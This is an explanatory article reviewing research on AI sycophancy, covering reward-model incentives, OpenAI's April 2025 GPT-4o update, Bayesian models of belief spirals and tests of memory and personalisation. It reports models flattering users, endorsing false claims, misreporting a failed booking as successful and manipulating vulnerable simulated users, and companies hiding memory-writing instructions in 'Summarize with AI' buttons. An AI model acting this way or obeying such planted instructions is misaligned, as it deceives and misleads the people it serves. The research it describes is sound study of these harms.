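A mild preference can therefore become an almost fixed habit. If a cook can serve each customer only one dish and knows that 60% of customers prefer soup to salad, the cook will please the most people by always serving soup. The penalty limits how far the chatbot moves towards doing the same.

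The same calculation can favour the truth. If 60% of raters preferred the correction, the model would end up giving it 98% of the time. The result also depends on how often the model gave the agreeable answer before training. If 60% of raters preferred the agreeable answer and the penalty were the same, a model that originally gave that answer once in a thousand times would give it only about 5% of the time after training.

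Real training only approximates this ideal, so Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. The agreeing answers received the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

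Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false claim. In the example above, a penalty of 0.405 would bring the model back to giving each answer half the time. Developers would need a reliable way to detect such agreement, which is difficult when a model agrees by choosing which facts to mention. The researchers have proved that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they have not tested it in training.

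### How much do raters favour agreement?

The best-known early evidence is from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The paper analysed 15,000 pairs of answers for which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had recorded which answer people chose. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Other things being equal, people also preferred truthful answers.

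Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time. This suggests that part of the model's apparent preference for flattery is a preference for fuller answers.

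Training on these scores had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly adjusted its feedback to suit what users had said they liked. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of several answers, the selected answers were less likely to repeat users' mistakes. The model was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model cannot have been the only cause.

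*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a newer study by researchers at Meta, finds a weaker and less consistent preference for agreeable answers. It examined three collections of human choices and checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the Anthropic collection, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time, less agreeable 24.9% of the time, and tied in the remaining cases. The figures for more and less agreeable were 28.4% and 19.8% in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 15.8% and 14.3% in Community Alignment, which gathers choices from people in five countries.

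Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two collections, close to the 60% in the worked example, and 52% of the time in the third. Even 52% would become 73% in the idealised calculation with a penalty coefficient of 0.1. But these figures include cases where the user was right, and the preference for agreement was often largest in those cases. Training on such choices could still teach a model to favour agreement, even if raters had good reasons for each choice.

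The preference datasets differed most when the user was wrong. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, preferred answers leaned 23.4 percentage points towards agreement in Chatbot Arena, but 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Developers may therefore be able to reduce sycophancy by changing whose preferences they collect and how they collect them.

Developers also use language models as judges, and these can introduce their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that might lead an AI judge to reward sycophancy, such as empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model with grading instructions that either emphasised or played down these values. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. This effect is modest, given that the researchers deliberately picked values likely to increase such agreement. Values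 they chose at random raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

### Training on users' own feedback

Paid raters usually judge conversations between a model and somebody else. Companies can also use users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost almost nothing to collect. But a user's messages may reveal which answers that user will reward. Shapira and colleagues suspect that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people with a mistaken belief will tend to favour answers that share it.

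In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme case of training on user approval. They trained small language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave a thumbs-up to answers that encouraged their harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from details about their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard sycophancy tests showed no difference between this model and the original.

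Attempts to fix the problem sometimes made it harder to see. In one task, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then removed from the training data conversations that another AI model judged harmful. The chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of making it.

The experiment used 2024 models and invented users, and the researchers wrote the bad feedback into the simulation, so it cannot show how often real feedback has this effect. It does show that average scores can hide serious harm to a few people, which matters for any company that judges its chatbot by overall satisfaction.

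### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI discovered the risks of user feedback in a product that 500 million people used each week. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, recounts that users complained the new version was obsequious. The model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

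By Sunday OpenAI had enough evidence to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a fuller account. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Each signal has a weight, as in a feed's ranking formula, but in training, correctness can be a signal of its own. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including some to memory, had together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy.

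OpenAI's checks before release had missed the problem. The update did well on the company's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare the results, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it based on the users' response and later called that decision "the wrong call".

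User approval had thus served as both the training target and the evidence that the training had worked. If people like an agreeable answer when their feedback trains the model, they will probably like it in the A/B test too.

This is strong evidence that the problem can arise in a real product, but its exact cause is less clear. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed. It promised to add sycophancy tests, give long-term satisfaction more weight, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results are good.

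### Memory, advertising and OpenAI's new rules

Chatbots can now use much more than thumbs-up ratings to predict what a user wants. According to CJR, AI companies are building tools that store conversations, search histories, social media feeds and other data. In the study of eighty ChatGPT users, 28% of the stored memories contained information that European privacy law treats as sensitive. Users can delete memories, but Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found in 2025 that deleted memories sometimes resurfaced.

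Other businesses have tried to write to these memories. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that 31 companies had put hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons, telling chatbots to remember a company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. This kind of personalisation would slant a chatbot's answers towards a seller's wishes instead of the user's.

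Advertising gives chatbot companies another reason to keep people coming back. OpenAI's advertising pilot reached annualized revenue of more than $100 million within six weeks of its launch. CJR connects this with a study in *Science* in which people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to reuse the models that gave them. The researchers call this a "perverse incentive" for developers. However, CJR reports no evidence that OpenAI has made its answers more agreeable to sell advertisements.

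OpenAI's published policy conflicts with this tendency. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take on more consequential tasks, they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. The Model Spec now has five central values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

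Several of the five core values in OpenAI's updated Model Spec bear on sycophancy. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new part of the spec explains how a model should use memories and earlier conversations to understand what the user intends and prefers. Using this information to leave out important facts that the user would dislike would conflict with honesty.

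A model may not follow its written rules. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the faulty GPT-4o update. OpenAI has said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version either, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz finds the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

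### Commercial reasons to disagree with users

Flattery can also drive away customers. A programmer who asks whether some code works will soon find out if the chatbot was only being agreeable, and a business that pays for legal research wants to know about the case its opponents will cite. For some tasks, developers can train models without relying on human approval. Shapira and colleagues note that software tests and proof checkers can reward correct work directly, so pleasing the user doesn't increase the reward.

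A reputation for objectivity is valuable too. CJR describes a study in which all twenty people interviewed preferred getting news from AI to going to a publisher's site, partly because they thought AI was less biased. A chatbot known for telling everyone what they wanted to hear could lose that advantage. Experiments also suggest that there is a limit to how much sycophancy users want, and the complaints about GPT-4o show that they can object quickly when it becomes obvious.

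But customers can only push back against problems they notice. The GPT-4o update praised people so heavily that many of them recognized the flattery, whereas someone who gets a politically slanted answer rarely sees what the chatbot told anyone else. Competition is therefore more likely to remove flattery that irritates people than slant they enjoy or cannot detect.

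## Mathematical models of belief under selective confirmation

A slant that users cannot see changes their beliefs only if they treat the slanted answers as evidence. Mathematical models can show what happens when they do, and which assumptions lead to false certainty or prevent it.

Several of these models assume that people follow Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

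new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the claim is false)

The quantity in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose you think a neighbour is as likely to be at home as not, so the odds are 1 to 1, and you see a light in the window. If the light is on 90% of the time when the neighbour is in and 30% of the time otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. But if a timer controls the light, it is equally likely to be on whether or not the neighbour is in, so the ratio is 1 and you have learned nothing. Someone who doesn't know about the timer will still become more confident that the neighbour is in.

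### A user, a bot and two headlines

Chandra and colleagues built their model to explain real cases in which people became dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. In the model, a conversation consists of many rounds, each with four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion, choosing at random in proportion to their beliefs. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
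2. The bot looks at two new pieces of evidence, such as a headline about a vaccine study and another about a child's reaction to a flu shot.
3. The bot reports one of them. An impartial bot picks at random and reports truthfully. A sycophantic bot gives whichever report will most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to make the report up.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot is impartial.

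The bot's sycophancy rate is the share of rounds in which it flatters the user. In the remaining rounds it is impartial.

In the simulations, vaccines are safe. Each piece of evidence has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards safety and a 2/5 chance of pointing towards danger, and the chances would be the other way round if vaccines were dangerous. A report of danger therefore multiplies the odds that vaccines are dangerous by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5, and a report of safety divides them by 1.5. A user who starts undecided and hears 12 more reports of danger than of safety ends up with odds of 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, which is just over 99% certainty that vaccines are dangerous.

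Chandra and colleagues treat 99% confidence in a false belief as the point at which someone might act on it, for instance by cancelling a vaccination. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates and counted how many users ever passed that point. Very few users did with an impartial bot, but half did with a bot that flattered in every round. Even a bot that flattered in one round out of ten misled significantly more users than the impartial one.

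In another test, a bot that made up reports at random misled fewer users than the sycophantic bot at every rate, because its errors didn't follow the user's opinion. When a sycophantic bot strengthens a false belief, the user voices that belief more often and so receives more support for it.

### How true statements can mislead

In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, preventing a bot from making things up reduced the number of users it misled. This "factual" bot could report only real evidence, but it still chose the piece that best suited the user. The number of misled users therefore still rose with the sycophancy rate, and the increase was significant even at a rate of one in ten.

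The reason is how often the bot can find evidence that agrees with the user. If the user says vaccines are dangerous, a factual bot can report danger unless both pieces of evidence point to safety, so it reports danger with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If the user says vaccines are safe, it reports danger only when both pieces point to danger, with probability 0.4² = 0.16. Let *q* be the probability the user currently assigns to vaccines being dangerous.

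| Bot | Chance of a report of danger if the user says "dangerous" | Chance if the user says "safe" | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Always flatters, never lies | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 + 0.48*q* |
| Always flatters, may lie | 1 | 0 | *q* |

These formulas and the figures in the next two paragraphs are calculated from the paper's parameters; the paper does not report them. Reports of danger and safety move the odds by equal factors in opposite directions, so the user tends to drift towards the falsehood whenever the overall chance of a report of danger is above one half. For the factual bot, this happens once *q* exceeds about 0.71, a threshold an undecided user crosses after hearing three more reports of danger than of safety. With no limit on the number of rounds, an undecided user has about a 15% chance of becoming more than 99% certain of the falsehood,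 compared with less than 1% if the bot is impartial.

The trap disappears if the factual bot's sycophancy rate is below about 42%, because even a user who is nearly certain of the falsehood will then tend to drift back towards the truth. For a bot that can lie, the threshold is about 17%. The simulations count anyone whose belief in the falsehood ever passes 99%, so at low rates some of these users would probably have recovered if the conversation had continued. Chandra and colleagues cite tests by Fanous and colleagues that put the rate at 50–70% for several leading models. If that is roughly right, the rate is high enough for the trap to exist.

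### Warning the user

The simulated users described so far knew nothing about sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its reports but not how often the bot is sycophantic. This user first treats every sycophancy rate as equally likely, then estimates the rate and the truth about vaccines together.

Far fewer informed users became certain of the falsehood. With a bot that could lie, the number was significantly above the impartial baseline only at sycophancy rates from 10% to 50%. It fell at higher rates because users quickly noticed that the bot always agreed with them and discounted what it told them. Their beliefs stayed near 50%, which protected them from delusion but meant they learned almost nothing.

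A factual bot misled informed users more often than one that could lie. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected truths are harder to detect statistically than lies. The table supports this. A bot that lies whenever necessary will agree with the user every time, but a factual bot sometimes has to report evidence the user will dislike, which makes it look more impartial.

Bayes' rule limits how often an informed user can go this badly wrong. To move from even odds on a claim to 99 to 1 in its favor, a user must have a conversation that is at least 99 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. When the claim is false, at most one user in 99 can have such a conversation. This limit applies to the average over all the sycophancy rates the user considered possible, so the share of misled users can be somewhat higher at a particular rate. The very large effects in the simulations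 thus come from users who are wrong about how the bot chooses its reports.

The paper's title correctly says that spiralling can happen "even in ideal Bayesians", but an ideal reasoner with false beliefs about the source is in much more danger than one with accurate beliefs. Small risks can still matter when a system has many users. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman's observation that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

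### When examples come from the user's own hypothesis

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a different kind of flattery. Its chatbot produces typical examples of what the world would look like if the user's hypothesis were true, rather than searching for the most persuasive evidence. The user mistakes these for examples from the real world.

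Suppose a user holds several hypotheses with different degrees of belief and voices one of them, *h\**, with probability *p*(*h\**). The chatbot then produces an example *d* with probability *p*(*d* | *h\**). Across everything the user might have voiced, the chance of getting example *d* is:

*p*(*d*) = sum over all *h\** of *p*(*d* | *h\**) × *p*(*h\**)

After seeing *d*, the user's belief in any hypothesis *h* becomes *p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*) ÷ *p*(*d*). To find the average new belief, multiply this by the chance of getting each example and add up the results:

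average new belief in *h* = sum over all *d* of [*p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*) ÷ *p*(*d*)] × *p*(*d*) = *p*(*h*)

The two *p*(*d*) terms cancel, and the probabilities of all possible examples under *h* add up to 1, so the user's average belief after the round equals the belief they started with. The same holds in every later round, so on average the conversation brings users no closer to the truth.

For example, a user might consider only two hypotheses, giving the true one a 30% chance and the false one 70%. Examples of type A appear 60% of the time if the true hypothesis holds and 40% if the false one does, and the rest are type B. The chatbot will produce an A with probability 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46, which will raise the user's belief in the true hypothesis to about 39%. It will produce a B with probability 0.54, which will lower that belief to about 22%. The average of the two outcomes,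 weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 30%.

But individual beliefs do not stay at 30%. Each example moves a user's belief up or down, and these shifts shrink toward zero only as the belief approaches 0% or 100%. Since the average has to remain at 30%, about 30% of users end up certain of the truth and about 70% certain of something false. The result is the same if each user picks one hypothesis at the start and keeps asking about it, because 70% of them will pick a false one and the chatbot will keep supporting it.

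This would be a serious loss for a group, but it might not show up in a simple survey, because average belief in the truth would be 30% both before and after. Beforehand, everyone held the same uncertain view, so they could have examined new evidence together. Afterwards, two people chosen at random would have a 42% chance of being certain of opposite things, and each would remember a long series of examples that seemed to prove them right. An unbiased source would have brought them all to the truth, since examples from the real world favour the hypothesis that best predicts them.

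The factual bot in Chandra and colleagues' model does less damage than Batista and Griffiths' chatbot, even though it picks its evidence to persuade. It has to choose from real evidence, which points towards the truth more often than not. Batista and Griffiths' chatbot uses no information about the world, so the truth has no advantage over any other hypothesis.

### What if users know better, or hear something else?

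The 70% figure depends on users mistaking where the examples come from. A user who knew that the chatbot was illustrating their own hypothesis would see that the examples were equally likely whether the hypothesis was true or false. The likelihood ratio would be 1, as with the light on a timer, and the user would stay at 30%. Batista and Griffiths also tested their account in a number puzzle experiment, but they note that the task was abstract and low-stakes.

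Both models also leave out everything the user hears from anyone else. The parameters in Chandra and colleagues' model give an idea of how much outside evidence would offset the bot's replies. If a user who is almost certain of the falsehood talks to a factual bot that flatters in every round, about 64 of 100 replies will favour the falsehood and 36 the truth, a surplus of 28 for the falsehood. Of 100 independent reports, about 60 will favour the truth and 40 the falsehood, a surplus of 20 for the truth. The user would therefore need about 140 independent reports to offset 100 replies, or 500 if the bot could lie.

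Stronger evidence would correct a false belief much faster. An observation that is 1,000 times as likely if the belief is false would undo about 17 confirming reports at once. A programmer whose code crashes gets evidence like this, but someone with a conspiracy theory may never get any. The calculation also assumes that the user weighs what outsiders say fairly, which members of an echo chamber don't do.

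In Chandra and colleagues' model, users could also remove the factual bot's slant by voicing each side equally often, whatever they believed. The bot would then report danger with probability 0.16 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.40, the same as an impartial bot. This wouldn't help with a bot that lies whenever it needs to, because that bot would confirm whichever side the user voiced.

The models also assume that people treat every reply as new, independent evidence. This becomes less reasonable as a conversation grows longer and more repetitive. If a chatbot makes the same point ten times in different words, a careful user should count it once.

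### Decoding a flatterer

Conlon and Schwardmann model users who expect flattery and correct for it. They built the model to explain how their own participants' choices could converge after the participants talked to a chatbot that favoured what each of them already thought.

In the model, two people start with different estimates of the best choice. An AI system has some information of its own and sends each person a message, which is its honest reading plus a slant towards that person's leaning. Each person subtracts the slant they expect, then averages the result with their original estimate. If *w* is the weight they give to the AI's advice, the change in the gap between them is:

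change in gap = *w* × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

Suppose two people are deciding how much of $100 to invest. One starts at $70 and the other at $30, a gap of $40. The AI's honest estimate of the right amount is $50, and each person gives its advice half the weight.

| Actual slant | Slant they expect | Amounts the AI suggests | Amounts they choose | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
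| $10 | $10 | $60 and $40 | $60 and $40 | $20 |
| $10 | $0 | $60 and $40 | $65 and $35 | $30 |
| $25 | $10 | $75 and $25 | $67.50 and $32.50 | $35 |
| $35 | $10 | $85 and $15 | $72.50 and $27.50 | $45 |

When two people each expect exactly the slant they get, the slant has no effect, because both work out the same honest reading and move towards it. If they expect no slant, they still converge, but by less. The gap between them grows only if the unexpected part of the slant is more than half the original gap, as in the last row.

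This model explains why users might safely talk to a chatbot they know is a little too agreeable. But if the strength of its flattery varies, users may be unsure how much to correct for it and should give its advice less weight. They then learn less from the advice, even if their corrections are right on average.

The informed users in Chandra and colleagues' model also know about flattery, yet some still reach false conclusions. The outcomes differ mainly because the flattery affects the information differently. Conlon and Schwardmann's AI adds a slant to an honest reading, so users can recover the reading by subtracting the slant. When a bot reports one headline and leaves out the other, the user cannot recover the missing headline this way. The user also has to estimate the bot's level of flattery from a conversation that the flattery has already shaped.

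A real chatbot can flatter users or omit things they need to know. A user may find it easy to discount "What a brilliant plan!", but discounting the praise won't reveal a risk that the chatbot never mentioned. The decoding model is therefore a good reason not to assume that flattery always misleads, but it is less reassuring about omissions. Conlon and Schwardmann also introduced the model to explain the experiment's results, so it isn't independent support for them.

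### How checking answers can encourage flattery

Users can also protect themselves by checking what a chatbot tells them. But *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows that checking only the surprising answers can give the chatbot an incentive to flatter users, even when nobody rewards agreement.

In one model, a company advertises how reliable its AI system is. A user asks about a subject where the system may be less reliable, and judges from the answer whether it is as good as advertised. The company decides in advance how the system turns what it knows into answers, to make the system look as reliable as possible.

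If users check all answers equally often, the company's best policy is to exaggerate rather than flatter. Suppose a user expects to owe no tax on a sale, but the system finds evidence suggesting a bill of $1,000. A very reliable system would give that evidence a lot of weight and might answer $900. A less reliable one should give its evidence less weight, so its honest answer might be $500. To seem more reliable, it has to give a figure above $500. More frequent checking reduces the exaggeration but never removes it.

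The incentive can reverse if users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones. Checks tend to expose the weaker system because its answers are usually further from the truth. The company therefore does better by moving some answers towards what the user expects, since users check those less often. In the tax example, the system might say $400.

Cheng and Reshidi prove that no pattern of checking makes complete honesty the company's best policy. They also find that flattery should vary by subject, disappearing where the system is nearly as reliable as advertised and where it has almost no information. This variation would make it harder to correct for flattery, because someone who had learned how much to discount a chatbot's advice on cooking could misjudge its advice on tax.

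The model assumes that companies choose their answers to protect their reputations, but the paper offers no evidence that any do. Its more useful lesson is that if users scrutinize only the answers they dislike, a system that learns from the errors they catch could come to give them false answers they like.

### Good advice and lost knowledge

A society can lose knowledge even when people receive accurate advice. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People need both to make good decisions. When they work to learn about their own case, they also add a little to the shared general knowledge, but they gain nothing personally from doing so.

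AI that gives good personal advice reduces people's reasons to learn, and so they contribute less. General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. In the model, it evolves from one generation to the next like this:

1 ÷ next stock = 1 ÷ (current stock + new contributions) + rate of change in the world

Suppose the stock is 5, people add 5 in each generation, and the rate of change is 0.1. The next stock is 1 ÷ (1/(5 + 5) + 0.1) = 5, so knowledge holds steady. If AI advice halves people's contributions to 2.5, the stock falls to about 4.3. Learning about your own case is less useful when you have less general knowledge to apply to it, so the next generation puts even less effort into learning.

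Whether this decline stops depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. If a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by less than 4%, knowledge settles at a lower level. If it reduces effort by more than 4%, knowledge can shrink to nothing once it falls below a tipping point. In that case, if AI accuracy is above a certain level, knowledge collapses no matter how much society starts with.

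In this model, moderately accurate advice can make people better off, but extremely accurate advice eventually makes them worse off. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help and make collapse less likely. The model supports the worry about collective reasoning but suggests a different cause, because people stop contributing when the advice is accurate rather than because it flatters them.

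The most extreme result relies on strong assumptions. In the basic version, AI contributes nothing to general knowledge, although the paper mentions AI's part in designing new proteins. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate some general knowledge without human effort, general knowledge no longer collapses all the way to zero. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who all make the same choice, and that the generations never overlap. Real societies include people who enjoy learning for its own sake, and older people who can teach the young what they learned before AI. Robbins argues that including these older people would change the model's central results about stability.

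### Agreeing on the wrong answer

People can also keep their common ground and all be wrong. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a standard model of social learning, in which people repeatedly replace their estimate of some quantity with a weighted average of the estimates around them. The paper adds an AI system that learns from people's current beliefs and gives everyone the same answer. People include that answer in their next average, and the system then learns from their new estimates.

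Everybody in this model eventually agrees, but their shared estimate may differ from the plain average of their starting estimates, which is the best estimate available. If three members of a close-knit majority each estimate 12 and one outsider estimates 4, the plain average is 10. If 90% of the weight in the AI's training goes to the majority, its first answer will be 11.2. People will move towards that figure, and the system will then learn from beliefs it has already influenced.

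A designer could try to correct this by changing the weights, but would need to know how separate the groups are and how much each one relies on AI. Some range of weights improves on having no AI across a wide variety of societies if the system updates slowly enough, but none does if it updates too quickly. Giving extra weight to a minority can help when the groups are moderately separate, but when they are very separate, the feedback amplifies that bias too.

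When each local source specialises in one topic, it learns mainly from people who know about that topic. An error in one area then doesn't spread to the others, and the group learns more than it would without these sources. Replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one topic, even though everyone still ends up with the same answer.

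## Tests of language models: does knowing the user change the answer?

Only tests of real chatbots can show how often they flatter users and whether they do it more when they know who is asking, because in a simulation researchers choose how often the chatbot flatters.

### How often models side with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models affirmed something a user had done or was thinking of doing. Four came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and anyone can download the other seven.

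The researchers used three collections of questions. The first held 3,027 general requests for advice. The second held 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. In every case, readers had voted against the writer. The third held 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

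On average, the models affirmed the user in 51% of the Reddit disputes and 47% of the harmful cases. The second figure counts only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. The typical model gave such an answer to only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of them. The neutral answers weren't necessarily harmless, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral reply as approval.

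The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is probably a difference in percentage points rather than a ratio. On the Reddit posts, the human figure is 0%, because the researchers chose only posts where readers had condemned the writer, and no ratio can turn 0% into 51%. The headline figure is also about the average of the three results, 48, 51 and 47. On general advice, people affirmed the user 39% of the time and the models did so "48% more", which would be 87% as a difference but about 58% as a ratio. If the figures are differences, the models were more than twice as likely as people to affirm someone asking for ordinary advice, a much larger gap than the headline suggests.

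These models had no information about the users beyond what was in the question, so the results show a general tendency to agree. Other researchers have tested whether personal information increases this tendency.

### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain and colleagues recruited 38 students in the United States, who used a study chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one and sent it about 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. Each dilemma ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

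The models answered with no added context, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile distilled from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
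| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The memory profile contained less information about the student than the full conversations did, but it had a much larger effect on three of the models. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, mattered more than the information in it. Their check of two models' understanding of the students supports this, because those models were no more sycophantic when they had judged a student's personality correctly. Gemini's rate also rose by 9 points when the added text had nothing to do with any user.

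Perspective sycophancy, or framing information from the user's viewpoint, depends much more on knowing the person. Answering "no" will please almost anyone who asks "Was I wrong?", but a slanted political explanation will please only people on the side it favours. A model can't tailor the slant without inferring the user's politics, and a wrong inference may lead it to favour the other side.

The results fit this explanation. Students rated explanations of ten political topics, on a four-point scale, for how closely they matched their own views. Giving the models the students' conversations made no significant difference to these ratings on average. The students also rated how accurately each model guessed their politics. Explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher when students rated the guess very accurate than when the model had declined to guess. This is a modest correlation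 in two models, and students who reveal their politics to a chatbot may differ from other students in ways that affect their ratings.

### Someone else's profile

To check whether a profile has to fit the user, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users whose claims needed correction or at least some qualification. They compared answers written with the user's own profile, with someone else's and with none.

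Placing the right profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average. Every model showed an increase, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The wrong profile made little difference, and a long conversation about maths and science, with no profile, slightly reduced agreement.

This is stronger evidence that a profile's content matters than Jain and colleagues' results, because the wrong profiles had the same form and differed only in whom they described. But the average effect is much smaller than the 45 points for Gemini. The two tests used different questions and different definitions of sycophancy, so neither figure is a general estimate of memory's effect.

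How the user phrased the question mattered more than the profile. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who sounded unwilling to hear disagreement, and 14% of the time with those who sounded open to it. A chatbot can therefore adapt to a stranger's tone within a single message.

### What a memory leaves out

Tests with known correct answers show how a user's stored beliefs can mislead a model. For *Recalling Too Well*, researchers wrote conversations in which a simulated user expressed a mistaken belief. They then asked a model questions on the same subject and counted how often it gave the user's wrong answer when it would otherwise have answered correctly.

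When GPT-5.2 could reread the whole conversation, it changed its answer on 5.7% of the moral questions. When it had only the notes saved by Mem0, a commercial memory system, it changed its answer on 41.2%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2%. The moral questions came from a collection that left out controversial norms, so the models were giving up answers most people would accept. On science and medical questions, GPT-5.2's rate rose only from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%, depending on the memory system.

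Mem0 kept an average of about one short note from each moral conversation. A note may record what the user believes but not that the chatbot disagreed. When the researchers had the chatbot in the original conversation push back instead of supporting the user, the rate of wrong answers with Mem0 fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. With another system, Zep, it fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, which suggests that Zep kept some of the objections in its notes. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%.

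Remembering a user's correct beliefs improved models' answers as much as remembering mistaken ones worsened them. When the user had expressed a correct belief, models with memory systems correctly answered 72–87% of the moral questions they had previously got wrong. They were deferring to the user's stored belief whether it was true or false. A chatbot with memory could therefore give better answers to people who are usually right and worse answers to people who are often wrong.

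### Advisers and debating partners

Knowing the user can also make a model more willing to challenge them. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models short descriptions of invented users, with details such as age, education and personality. GPT-4o Mini then compared each personalised answer with one written without the description. If the descriptions had no effect, GPT-4o Mini would pick each kind of answer about half the time.

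On general requests for advice, the judge found the personalised answer more emotionally supportive 66% of the time, but more accepting of how the user had framed the problem only 27% of the time. The models seem to have used personal details to suggest that the real problem was something else. For example, an adviser who knows that someone is anxious might question that person's belief that their colleagues dislike them.

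In debates the effect was reversed. Each model received an argument for one side of an issue, and the user replied, "I strongly disagree with your argument." The personalised reply was more open to the user's position 73% of the time. In a further test with one model, basic demographic details alone produced this effect, but neutral text unrelated to the user did not.

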